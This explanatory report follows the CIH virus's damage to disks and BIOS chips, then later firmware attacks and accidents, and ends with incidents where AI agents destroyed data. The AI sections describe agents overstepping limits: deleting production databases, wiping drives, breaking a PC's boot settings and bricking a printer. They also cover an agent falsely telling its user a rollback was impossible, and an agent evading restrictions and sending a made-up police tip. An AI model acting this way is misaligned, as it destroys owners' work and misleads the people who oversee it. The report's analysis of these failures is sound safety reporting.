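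Automating the repair for other people's disks took Gibson much longer. Some disks contained remnants of an earlier file system, which his program at first misidentified as the current one. Partition Magic, a popular disk-partitioning program, laid out FAT32 differently from Microsoft's own tools. Some victims had already tried to repair their disks with Microsoft's partitioning program, which left a partition table that looked healthy and caused Gibson's program to stop. He released a version that only analysed the damage, and asked people to test it so that the finished program would not make anything worse.

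Gibson released FIX-CIH on 19 May, 23 days after the virus struck. At first it could restore only the first partition, and only if that used FAT32. The 28 May version could restore the others too, and a day later Gibson added a way to recover later partitions when the first was FAT16 and had been lost. Gibson Research Corporation's *FIX-CIH FREE Virus Data Recovery!* says that "many thousands" had used the program successfully by then. This is Gibson's own count, and he could not know how many victims had tried the program and given up without writing to him.

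There is less evidence on commercial recovery products. Gibson Research Corporation's *FIX-CIH Recovery Stories*, a collection of thank-you letters, includes one from a user who had first tried Tiramisu, a program from the recovery company Ontrack. He thought it failed because his disk was larger than 8 gigabytes. Another user wrote that similar products were priced at $60 to $500 and complained that they didn't recover everything. These letters come from satisfied users of a rival product, so they are weak evidence about the commercial products and can't show how often Ontrack succeeded.

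A complete recovery also brought back the virus. Users who scanned their restored disks found between 153 and 450 infected files and had to clean them before the next trigger date. One user found that CIH had infected the virus scanner. Ducklin points out that deleting the infected files was no solution, because they were the programs people needed.

### Ruined firmware

FIX-CIH could not help with the BIOS. Gibson told owners whose PCs would not start at all to repair the firmware first, or to move the hard disk into a computer with a working motherboard. On experts' advice, he warned that most boards offered no means of recovery. (A few had the protected recovery program described earlier.)

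A technician with a chip programmer could save the board if the BIOS chip sat in a socket rather than being soldered down. The technician could also replace a socketed chip with one that already held the right BIOS. In 1998, Iowa State University sent every department a cleaning diskette and warned that the virus might make it necessary to replace the BIOS chip.

Kaspersky was more pessimistic, writing that on most PCs the chip could not be recovered and the whole motherboard had to be replaced, and that replacing the entire computer was sometimes cheaper. He may have been thinking of what ordinary owners and repair shops could do, since someone with a chip programmer could rewrite a socketed chip without much trouble. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many victims had socketed chips and how many had soldered ones.

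### How many PCs lost their firmware?

There are two indications of how often CIH's BIOS attack succeeded, but neither comes from a representative sample. About one in seven US callers to Data Fellows, the Finnish antivirus company later renamed F-Secure, reported BIOS damage. Sophos estimated that about 75% of PCs in the UK were immune to the BIOS attack.

Applied to 100 PCs on which the payload went off, the two clues give the following:

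- One in seven is about 14 PCs that needed hardware repair. The other 86 had only disk damage.
- If 75 were immune, at most 25 needed hardware repair. The true number would be lower if some of the vulnerable PCs had their write protection switched on.

The results are reasonably close, but that may be luck. People with a completely dead PC might have been more likely to call Data Fellows because they were more desperate for help, or less likely because they assumed the hardware had failed and took the PC to a shop without suspecting a virus. Callers could also confuse the two kinds of damage, because both leave a PC unbootable. And one person could call on behalf of a whole office, as the Russian complaints of 2000 show.

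The Sophos figure describes PCs in general, in a country where CIH did little damage. Most victims were in places such as South Korea and Turkey, where the mix of motherboards may have differed. Ducklin doesn't explain how Sophos made the estimate.

If both clues held worldwide, Kaspersky's half a million incidents would include roughly 70,000 to 125,000 PCs with ruined firmware. This estimate multiplies a rough guess by an unrepresentative share, so it shows only the likely scale. Even so, CIH very probably did not ruin the firmware of most of the PCs it struck.

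### Four degrees of irreversibility

CIH ran the same payload everywhere, but some owners recovered everything for free while others lost years of work. The outcomes fall into four degrees, based on who could restore the earlier state and how much that cost.

1. **Undone by software.** The owner of a FAT32 disk could restore it with a free program, provided the PC still started from a floppy disk. The cost was up to three weeks of waiting and some hours of cleaning up.
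2. **Undone with outside equipment.** This covers a socketed BIOS chip, which the owner could not restore with the PC alone. A recoverable disk in a PC with dead firmware also belongs here if its owner had to borrow another computer.
3. **Made good by replacement.** With a soldered chip, the owner usually had to buy a motherboard or a whole PC. This was compensation, but the new board did the same job.
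4. **Never undone.** If the only copy of a file was on a FAT16 first partition, or on a disk that someone had since erased and reused, the owner might get back fragments or nothing.

A single PC could suffer several of these at once. One of Gibson's correspondents lost both his BIOS and his hard disk, and got his data back a month later, once the machine was working again. Another had to buy a new motherboard but recovered his disk.

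Damage could also become easier to reverse after it was done. Most owners could not repair a wiped FAT32 disk on 27 April, but by the end of May the repair was easy. Damage to a soldered chip had once required a new motherboard, but Ducklin wrote in 2018 that many hackerspaces, or community workshops, could by then remove the chip, reprogram it and put it back with the help of a small pizza oven.

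Owners could also make the damage worse. One letter writer's company had bought two computers, and CIH struck both before he had installed antivirus software. He tinkered with his own, lost patience, and reformatted it. Then he remembered Gibson's company, and FIX-CIH recovered the other. He believed he could have saved both if he had waited.

### Lost files were often the more final loss

A ruined BIOS could be replaced, but lost personal files, such as a thesis or family photographs, could not. The BIOS was a mass-produced program, so the manufacturer had the original and thousands of other boards held identical copies. If a copy couldn't restore the board, the owner could buy another motherboard. The firmware damage drew the attention because it was new, and it was harder for owners to repair at home than the damage to their data.

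Having a backup made a big difference. One man who kept the accounts of six shops on his PC had backups of them, mostly less than a week old. He loaded them onto another computer and got the business running again before FIX-CIH existed. He had not backed up his contact book or his family pictures, including one of his mother on her wedding day, and he recovered those only because the disk was recoverable.

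Having a backup wasn't always enough. A Norwegian couple, Tor Erik and Nina, had kept a diary of Nina's pregnancy and copied it to a separate disc, but the disc turned out to be faulty. The recovery program FIX-CIH restored the original. It could not have recovered the diary from a FAT16 disk with a single partition, even if the virus had left the BIOS untouched.

Kaspersky recalled a woman in tears because her husband had lost several years' worth of work. She asked him about recovering the hard drive.

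## Has software destroyed firmware since, on purpose or by accident?

In the same June 1999 column in Virus Bulletin, Kaspersky pointed out that Chen had released the source code of his viruses, so any virus writer could copy the routine that ruined the BIOS. He thought it "very possible" that the routine would turn up in viruses for the older DOS system and in macro viruses, which infected documents and made up about 80% of the magazine's reports that April. He wrote that users were "in big danger" until hardware makers fixed the problem.

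He already had one example, a new DOS virus that contained CIH's firmware routine. It was probably Emperor, which the same issue describes on its news page. Emperor appeared in mid-May 1999 and could erase the hard disk and corrupt the BIOS, although it was not a variant of CIH.

Very little software has destroyed firmware since CIH. In 2018, Ducklin wrote that the BIOS attack "never caught on" apart from a few copycat variants of CIH. Sophos collects malware from customers around the world, so it would very likely have noticed a widespread imitator. Kaspersky was right that the routine was easy to copy and that someone would do so, but he greatly overestimated how many people would.

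### Why so few imitators?

Attacks that destroy firmware may be rare because they make no money. Ducklin says Chen was showing off, but malware later became a business, and a PC that can't start can't send spam or show its owner a ransom demand. Speaking about a later attack on routers, an IT professional told IT Brew (2024) that such attacks are rare because the attacker gains nothing from them.

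Money can't be the whole explanation, since plenty of virus writers in 1999 wanted attention, as Chen did. Their problem was that the routine worked on only some PCs. If about three-quarters of British machines were immune, a virus writer who wanted to do the most damage would do better by wiping disks, which worked on nearly all of them.

Firmware stayed exposed on many PCs for at least a decade after CIH, but hardly anyone attacked it. Some BIOSes still accepted unsigned updates in 2009, so better protection explains only part of why attacks were rare.

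If lack of profit and varied hardware were the main reasons, the exceptions should come from attackers who want disruption more than money and who find many identical devices in one place. The attacks since 2022 fit this fairly well.

### Satellite modems, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack knocked tens of thousands of satellite modems off KA-SAT, a European broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Most of the modems outside Ukraine went offline within about 45 minutes.

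The attackers had entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network where the operator managed its customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems, which overwrote important data in their flash memory and left them unable to connect.

Viasat found no damage to any component and no tampering with the firmware, and it says a factory reset fully restores a modem. Even so, it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors by 30 March. Some modems quickly received a repair over the air, but for others a replacement was the fastest way to get the customer back online. Viasat gives the number of affected modems only as "tens of thousands", so the replacements could account for most of them or fewer than half.

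A technician could undo the damage this attack did to flash memory, but the company still chose to replace much of the equipment. Customers scattered across Europe needed their connection back, and sending them new modems was easier than getting the old ones repaired.

### Home routers in the United States, October 2023

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, a very large number of home and small-office routers belonging to one American internet provider stopped working. About 49% of the provider's modems disappeared from internet scans. Owners reported a steady red light, and the provider's support staff told them they needed new units. The main account is *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024) by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the telecoms company Lumen.

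The usual figure for this attack is over 600,000 routers, which IT Brew repeated. Black Lotus Labs revised its report on 7 June 2024 and now gives the number as "hundreds of thousands". It believes the attack mainly hit routers made by ActionTec, and that other models may have vanished from the scans because the provider was trying to limit the damage. The report's only separate figure for ActionTec devices is a drop of about 179,000 addresses between 27 and 28 October, which excludes any lost in the first two days.

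The share of customers who needed a replacement is therefore probably below 49%, but nobody has published the exact figure. Even the lower count is more than the 70,000 to 125,000 PCs whose firmware CIH may have ruined in 1999.

Black Lotus Labs never recovered the program that did the damage. Owners had to replace the hardware, whereas a factory reset would have fixed most other faults, so it infers that the firmware was corrupted. It also concludes with high confidence that the damage was deliberate, partly because a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect only that manufacturer's models. The revision weakens this argument, since the affected routers now seem to have been mostly ActionTec models. The better evidence is that the provider's network had been in contact with servers that distributed Chalubo, a remote-control program for hijacked routers.

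Chalubo also supports the profit explanation. Black Lotus Labs counted more than 330,000 internet addresses worldwide with confirmed infections that October, and about 45 control panels from which people ran the infected devices. Only one panel was used in the destruction. The people running the others had similar access to routers but kept them working, and some used them to flood websites with traffic.

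Much of the provider's territory is rural. Black Lotus Labs warned that the outage may have cut residents off from emergency services and prevented farmers from monitoring their crops remotely during the harvest.

### Energy sites in Poland, December 2025

The closest and most recent match to CIH's firmware attack came on 29 December 2025. In freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson.

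At most of the farms, the attackers installed corrupt firmware on the controllers that connected the site to the grid operator, which made the controllers restart endlessly. At other farms, they deleted the controllers' files. The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

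The controllers still had their factory-set passwords. Some could also check the signature on new firmware, but owners had to turn this feature on, and none had. Even the check might not have been enough, because it had a flaw that a newer version fixes. Still, the situation was very similar to that of 1998, when many motherboards with a write-protect jumper shipped with writing enabled.

At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to wipe the computers' disks, but the plant's security software blocked them. They also attacked a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the smaller plant's steam turbine and water treatment system shut down. Contractors were working there that day, and the plant's staff at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake.

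The staff began repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the affected controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups of the control programs, and no customer lost heat or power. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, the danger described in Regenscheid's draft. The attackers had damaged the partition table of another controller, which they had used to get in, and it stayed unbootable even after a factory reset.

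Manufacturing Business Technology reprinted the US authorities' conclusion that industrial devices "can be permanently damaged" if they don't verify their firmware. If an operator can't yet install an update that adds verification, its emergency plans should allow for devices that no longer work.

The best-known attacks on equipment in the autumn of 2026 involved changes to settings. In October, an attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, according to *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026). *New Wave of Refrigeration Cyberattacks Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported more attacks in November, in which hackers changed refrigeration settings and shops had to withdraw food. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI then urged owners to secure their refrigeration controllers, according to *CISA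 and the FBI Warn Of Attacks against Industrial Refrigeration Controllers* (Paganini, 2026). Correcting a temperature setting takes moments but doesn't make spoiled food safe again.

### A cleanup that reached the firmware, 2016

Those attacks were all deliberate, but legitimate software with system-level permission has also left machines unbootable without the person in charge intending it.

In January 2016, the owner of an MSI notebook tried to remove an old Linux installation by running a command that deletes every file. According to Gadgets 360, the screen then stayed dark, the disk light came on for a second, and "nothing else happens".

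Linux presents many things as files that are not stored on the disk. These included the firmware variables, small records that UEFI firmware keeps in flash memory, such as the order in which to try the disks. They were in a folder that an administrator could write to, so the command deleted them along with everything else.

On most computers this should have done little harm, because the firmware can create new variables. But some manufacturers had used the variables to store data that the firmware needed to start and could not recreate. The Next Web (2016) called an affected laptop "unrecoverable" and reported that only MSI models were then known to have the problem. Nobody seems to have counted the affected computers, but there were probably few.

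Linux developers disagreed about whose fault it was. *efi*, Jones's note accompanying the kernel change, calls the manufacturers' designs "100% bugs" but says that in the meantime it shouldn't be easy to ruin a machine by accident. But some programs have good reasons to delete variables. The developers found it impractical to work out which deletions were safe, so they locked every variable except those on a short list. A program must unlock a locked variable before deleting it.

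An administrator can still unlock a variable and delete it, so the lock offers little protection against someone who intends harm. It does stop a command meant for something else from reaching the firmware. Signed updates would not have helped, because nobody had tried to install an update, and the BIOS lock that NIST recommends does not have to cover such settings.

### Ubuntu and the locked BIOS, 2017

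In October 2017, Canonical released version 17.10 of Ubuntu, its edition of Linux. Some people who installed it, mostly on Lenovo laptops, could no longer save changes to their BIOS settings. Many also could not start the laptop from a USB stick.

The cause was a driver for the flash chip that holds the firmware. On certain chips, it left the memory read-only, so the laptops' owners could no longer change it. In CIH's time, the problem was that the chip accepted any change. Forshee (2017) removed the driver on Intel's advice in Canonical's fix, *Disable CONFIG_SPI_INTEL_SPI_PLATFORM to fix bios corruption*, and remarked that the driver "was never really meant for end users anyway".

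The public bug report, *corrupted BIOS due to Intel SPI bug in kernel* (antoniolli), lists 19 Lenovo models and 13 from other makers. It shows 157 people as affected, which must be a minimum, because most owners would never have found the page. Linux developers had already written a fix for kernel version 4.14, but Ubuntu 17.10 used 4.13. One Ubuntu developer was at first "not yet convinced" that Ubuntu was to blame and sent people to Lenovo. Lenovo's Greek office told the owner of several school laptops that it had never heard of the problem and that new motherboards might be the only solution.

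Canonical withdrew the Ubuntu 17.10 download in December and planned to restore it on 11 January 2018, according to OMG! Ubuntu's *Lenovo BIOS corrupted by Ubuntu 17.10* (2018). Around the New Year, Canonical also offered a repair. After the owner installed a corrected kernel and restarted, sometimes twice, the chip accepted changes again.

This worked only if the laptop could still start Ubuntu. One laptop could no longer start from USB, and when a routine update then broke the program that loads Ubuntu from the disk, its owner had no way to run the repair. The owner of a Fujitsu tablet was stuck for the same reason.

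Others had paid for hardware work before the free repair existed. One removed the BIOS chip with hot air, copied its contents and fitted a newly programmed chip. Another had the motherboard replaced twice. As with the disks that CIH wiped, some owners could have avoided a good deal of trouble by waiting a few weeks, but they had no way of knowing that.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

By far the largest accident came from Falcon, a security program made by the American company CrowdStrike that watches business computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel and loads early in startup to catch malware that also loads early. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of detection rules.

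On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how several small mistakes combined:

1. The definition for one type of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20.
2. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never had to look at it. The tests used rules of the same kind and passed.
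3. A new rule required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the rule because it too assumed that there would be 21.
4. Falcon tried to read the missing piece and reached memory it should not have touched. In an ordinary program, this would normally crash only that program. In the kernel, it brought down Windows.

CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for these files, so the new one did not go to a small group of machines first. CrowdStrike (2024) says that the crashes affected Windows computers that were online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates the number of affected computers at 8.5 million. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other essential services.

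The repair was simple. According to GeekWire, it involved starting the machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and deleting the faulty file. But a computer that crashed during startup often couldn't download a correction, so in many cases someone had to go to the machine in person. By 29 July, the number of computers running Falcon was about 1% below its level before the update, a gap about the size of the normal weekly variation.

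CrowdStrike's update stopped roughly 17 times as many machines as Kaspersky estimated CIH did, and nearly all were working again within ten days. Their firmware still worked and their disks were still readable, so the repair could use every boot stage that runs before the fault.

Microsoft has since tried to remove the need for repair visits. Its Windows IT Pro Blog describes quick machine recovery, which can find and fix a startup fault from Windows' separate recovery system. It is on by default in the Home edition, but companies that manage their own PCs have to enable it. Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available* (June 2026) announced a way to return a whole PC to an earlier state, including programs, settings and the user's files on the Windows volume. Microsoft is still testing a third tool, which reinstalls Windows over the internet, according to Petri's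 *Microsoft Previews Cloud Rebuild for Windows 11 Recovery from Boot Failures*.

These tools would help a lot in another CrowdStrike outage, but much less against CIH. All of them need working firmware, and point-in-time restore keeps its copies on the PC, where a program that wipes the disk could destroy them too.

### What the accidents add

| Case | Intent | Authority | Layer damaged | Machines | Repair |
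|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Attack | Operator's management network, which the attackers had entered | Data in flash memory | Tens of thousands | Factory reset or update; nearly 30,000 replacements shipped |
| US routers, 2023 | Very probably an attack | Unknown | Probably firmware | Hundreds of thousands | New router |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Attack | Mostly accounts with factory-set passwords | Controller firmware, files and settings | Controllers at more than 30 sites | Backups at the smaller heat plant, where one controller stayed unbootable |
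| Linux firmware variables, 2016 | Accident | The owner's, as administrator | Firmware variables | Probably few | None known at the time |
| Ubuntu 17.10, 2017 | Accident | Operating system the owner had installed | Flash memory stuck as read-only | At least 157 people affected | Software if Ubuntu still started, otherwise a new chip or board |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | Kernel driver the customer had installed | Windows startup | 8.5 million | Deleting one file, often by hand |

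The accidents show that software can do damage without malice. The notebook's owner, Canonical and CrowdStrike all had permission to do what they did and meant no damage, but they misjudged what their actions would affect. These cases fill part of the gap in the argument from CIH, which by itself shows only what happens when a program's author wants to destroy something.

Intent can also be hard to judge from the damage. Staff at the Polish heat plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, and Ubuntu users spent weeks arguing over whether the cause was a Linux bug or a defective Lenovo BIOS.

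In these six cases, only deliberate attacks led to the replacement of equipment by the tens of thousands. The two accidents that affected firmware seem to have ruined few machines, and the one that stopped millions of machines didn't affect their firmware. We can't tell from six cases how often such accidents happen, because nobody counts the updates and cleanups that go as planned.

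## What have AI agents destroyed so far?

AI agents have deleted databases, wiped disks and left a PC unbootable, mostly during routine jobs and with access someone had given them. These accidents were much like those of the notebook's owner and Canonical. None of the well-documented cases involved ruined firmware, though one agent left a 3D printer unusable.

### A PC that would not start

The closest parallel to CIH happened in 2024 to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He asked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model only to find his desktop computer on his home network and connect to it.

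Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reports that the agent's first search found nothing, so it tried other ways of listing the devices on the network until it reached the desktop. It needed no password because Shlegeris had set up stored keys that logged him in automatically. His account also had administrator rights, which gave the agent system-level permission on a machine he had only asked it to find.

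The agent then began to upgrade the PC's software, including the Linux kernel. The upgrade was slow, so the agent looked into the delay. When the upgrade finished, the PC still wasn't using the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings of the boot loader, which starts the operating system from the disk. Shlegeris had noticed by this point, but was "amused enough to just let it continue". After that, the PC no longer started.

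The agent had changed only settings on the disk, and the firmware still worked, though the failure looks the same as CIH to someone pressing the power button. Someone who knew Linux could start the machine from a USB stick and correct the settings, or at worst reinstall the system. An owner with less experience might have taken the PC to a shop. This is very probably the first of the four degrees of irreversibility, damage that software can undo.

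An administrator might reasonably have taken any of these steps, and the agent didn't have to break in anywhere. It went wrong because it kept going after it had finished its task and treated each new obstacle as something to fix.

### Two databases that came back

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. He had worked with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. The agent could still write to the production database, which held the app's real data, and it deleted a database of executive contacts.

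When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work, according to Fortune (2025). In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and reported that it worked.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin did so manually. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive that credits Replit with the recovery and describes the failure as not catastrophic. Both accounts agree that the data was recovered, so this too was damage of the first degree.

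The false answer could easily have been the more harmful mistake. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. The recovery path existed, but Lemkin was relying on the agent to tell him about it. A customer who believed the answer might have started again from nothing, like the CIH victim who reformatted his disk too soon.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the live project.

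The second case began on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

An AI agent ran into a barrier and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that held PocketOS's production database at its cloud provider, Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* says that a single request deleted the database and all volume-level backups. Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took nine seconds.

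The agent could do this because it used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that allowed far more than the staging task required. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* calls the token "broadly scoped" and records disruption to the company's rental customers, who had not chosen to use an agent.

Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backup. Within days it restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, and widened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. Crane could not reverse the deletion himself because he had no copy he could reach, but Railway could with its own systems. This is the second degree, in which the owner needs someone else's equipment.

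Fortune (2026) interviewed Alexey Grigorev, whose agent deleted production data after he had removed safety checks that should have stopped it. He said that AI assistants save a lot of time and that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test version and destroyed it, as the Russian news site SecurityLab reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026). The agent had unrestricted rights, and the backups restored only part of the data.

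### Wiped disks and lost files

Agents that run on a person's own computer have caused some of the more lasting losses. In late 2025, a developer using Antigravity, Google's new coding tool, asked its agent to clear a project's cache (temporary files that a program can recreate). The agent erased the entire D: drive instead. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) traces the story to a post on Reddit.

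The developer had switched on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking first. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent misread the request and issued a system-level command. It then apologised and suggested recovery software. The AI Incident Database records that the user said recovery largely failed and that Google said it was investigating. Any file that existed only on that drive therefore belongs to the fourth degree, damage that nobody can undo.

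CIH left most of a disk's contents in place. Many of today's solid-state drives clear a file's space soon after it is deleted, so recovery software can find little.

Several similar reports followed:

- In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had meant to remove a few project folders and had included the user's whole home folder by mistake.
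- A developer asked OpenAI's Codex to delete some temporary files and lost the contents of a hard drive. Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* lays part of the blame on the developer, who ran the faulty command.
- On 21 July 2026, a user of Antigravity was downloading scientific papers and processing maps on a Windows 11 laptop when, according to the user's forum post *CRITICAL BUG*, the agent wiped the C: drive. That drive normally holds Windows itself, so this would have left the laptop unbootable. Nobody seems to have confirmed the report.
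- In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

That last figure works out to about 466 files a second. Even a user watching the screen would have lost thousands of files before reaching the keyboard.

In most of these cases, the agent performed the right kind of action on the wrong target. The commands for clearing a cache and deleting a drive can differ by only a few characters, and the operating system carries out either one if the account has permission. In the cases of PocketOS and Shlegeris's PC, the agent instead met an obstacle and chose a drastic way past it.

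The most expensive loss may have been a television season. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production company's server reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The broadcast was weeks away. The backup also failed, and the company has to edit the season again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

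The company can re-edit the season only if the original footage survived. It will then have a season to broadcast, but the cut will be different, and the company will have done months of work twice. This is the third degree, where the owner replaces what was lost.

### Printers, televisions and the missing firmware case

The best-documented damage to a device was to a 3D printer whose touch screen kept freezing. Its owner, Jake Spencer Walklate, turned to Claude after the manufacturer didn't answer his request for help. *Thanks a lot Claude* (Walklate, 2026) describes how he and Claude gained remote control of the printer and ran some sensible tests. They tried older software, checked the memory chips for faults, and measured how much memory each program used.

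Claude then suspected the network connection. It wrote a change to the printer's startup sequence that switched off networking and ran an endless loop, which fully occupied the printer's only processor core. The screen didn't work, and with networking off, Walklate had no way to connect and remove the change. Claude apologised for "bricking" the printer, or making it unusable, and had no further suggestions.

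Walklate found a fix among hobbyists who modify these printers. The main chip's maker had built in a recovery mode that can't be overwritten and takes instructions over a cable. He used this mode, a second computer and the hobbyists' tools to repair the damaged files by hand. The original freezing was caused by a slash in his street address, which the manufacturer's online service couldn't handle, and not by the printer's network hardware. Deleting his account details stopped it.

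The damage affected the parts of the printer's storage that hold its applications and settings, but the software that starts the machine was intact. Walklate needed outside equipment, so the case belongs to the second degree. Without the built-in recovery mode, he might have had to replace the circuit board. The evidence is one owner's account, but it is detailed, and he had little reason to invent the part about his address.

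In a milder case, described in onlydole's *I let AI fix my printer*, Claude took four minutes to make an office printer keep printing when it reported low toner. The owner let it continue optimising, and over the next 47 minutes its changes made the printer restart repeatedly and forget the Wi-Fi password, which the owner typed in three times with arrow keys. The toner setting also reverted, so Claude had to change it again. The owner concluded that Claude had access to a system "it can read but shouldn't write to".

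Some smart TVs were reportedly bricked after their owners used an AI agent to remove advertisements. In October 2026, a developer named Gathin gave Claude Code the model number of his parents' Xiaomi TV. The agent found the set over Wi-Fi, removed 25 of Xiaomi's software packages and wrote a new home screen without advertisements. *스마트TV 광고 떼는 클로드 코드 열풍…조회 620만 속 벽돌 된 TV도 나왔다* (송, 2026) reports Gathin's claim that a few thousand people did the same within two days, on sets from several manufacturers.

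If a television stops working after an agent modifies it, the agent may have removed an app that the rest of the system needs rather than ruined the firmware, and a factory reset might repair it. Some of the projects include precautions against such damage. For example, dumbtv needs no administrator rights, writes nothing to the system area, and comes with a script that reverses every step.

No AI agent is confirmed to have destroyed the firmware of a router or a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip, found in appliances and sensors). It is less clear whether an agent has ruined a PC's BIOS or one of the chips that let administrators control a server remotely. A company that lost a server this way could replace the board and would have little reason to report it.

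### Where the losses fall on the scale

| Case | Access the agent had | Loss | What restored it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's PC, 2024 | Administrator rights through stored keys | PC unbootable | Software could, since the firmware worked | Probably 1 |
| Replit, 2025 | Live database | Executive contacts | Rollback | 1 |
| Antigravity, 2025 | User's files, with no approval needed | Contents of the D: drive | Recovery largely failed | 4 for files with no other copy |
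| PocketOS, 2026 | Token valid far beyond the task | Live database and volume backups | Cloud provider | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Unrestricted rights | Live database | Backups, in part | 1 for some data, 4 for the rest |
| Swedish TV season, 2026 | Production server | Final cut | A new edit | 3 |
| 3D printer, 2026 | Remote control of the printer | Printer unusable | Second computer, cable and built-in recovery mode | 2 |
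| Office printer, 2026 | Printer settings | Wi-Fi and toner settings | Owner and agent re-entered them | 1 |

Recovery depended on whether somebody had a copy that the agent had not reached, and had little to do with the size of the deletion. Railway restored a company's entire production database, while the owner of a single D: drive lost most of what was on it. The outcomes for the wiped Mac, the drive that Codex erased and the 48,000 files also depended on whether their owners had backups.

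### Measured rates

Developers can test for destructive behaviour in controlled conditions, where they can at least count how many attempts went well. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview this way and published the results in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises the relevant figures.

One test had models do programming work in Claude Code, the kind of work in which real accidents have happened. The testers wrote the opening of the model's response and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases. The older Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, did so in 40% to 48%.

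A prefilled opening can lead a model to continue actions it might never have started on its own, so Opus 4.6's rate of nearly half doesn't measure how often it destroyed something in ordinary jobs. The test is more useful for comparing models, and the newer model's rate was about half the older one's.

In another of the card's tests, the total failure rate fell much further, from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview failed about one time in five in a different test, so a single "destructive action rate" for a model is incomplete without a description of what the testers asked it to do.

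Anthropic also monitored the model in actual use, where an automated system found it circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual responses. But an agent may produce a hundred or more completions during a single task. If the events were independent, up to about 1% of 100-completion tasks would include one, and possibly far fewer. Anthropic still urged the model's early users not to deploy it unmonitored.

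The figures are Anthropic's own and describe Mythos Preview, a model it has since followed with newer versions. They cover only one developer, so readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI's or Google's agents are more or less careful.

### Going around instead of stopping

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody had intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data, and got around limits on its web-page reader. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

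Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, and nothing in its four categories of behaviour involves a destroyed disk or device. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives the example of a homicide tip that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, which it could not have done.

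The four degrees describe damaged computers, so they don't fit this case very well. Claude could not take the message back after sending it. The police could discard it, but only after someone had spent time on it, and a more plausible false tip might have led them toward an innocent person.

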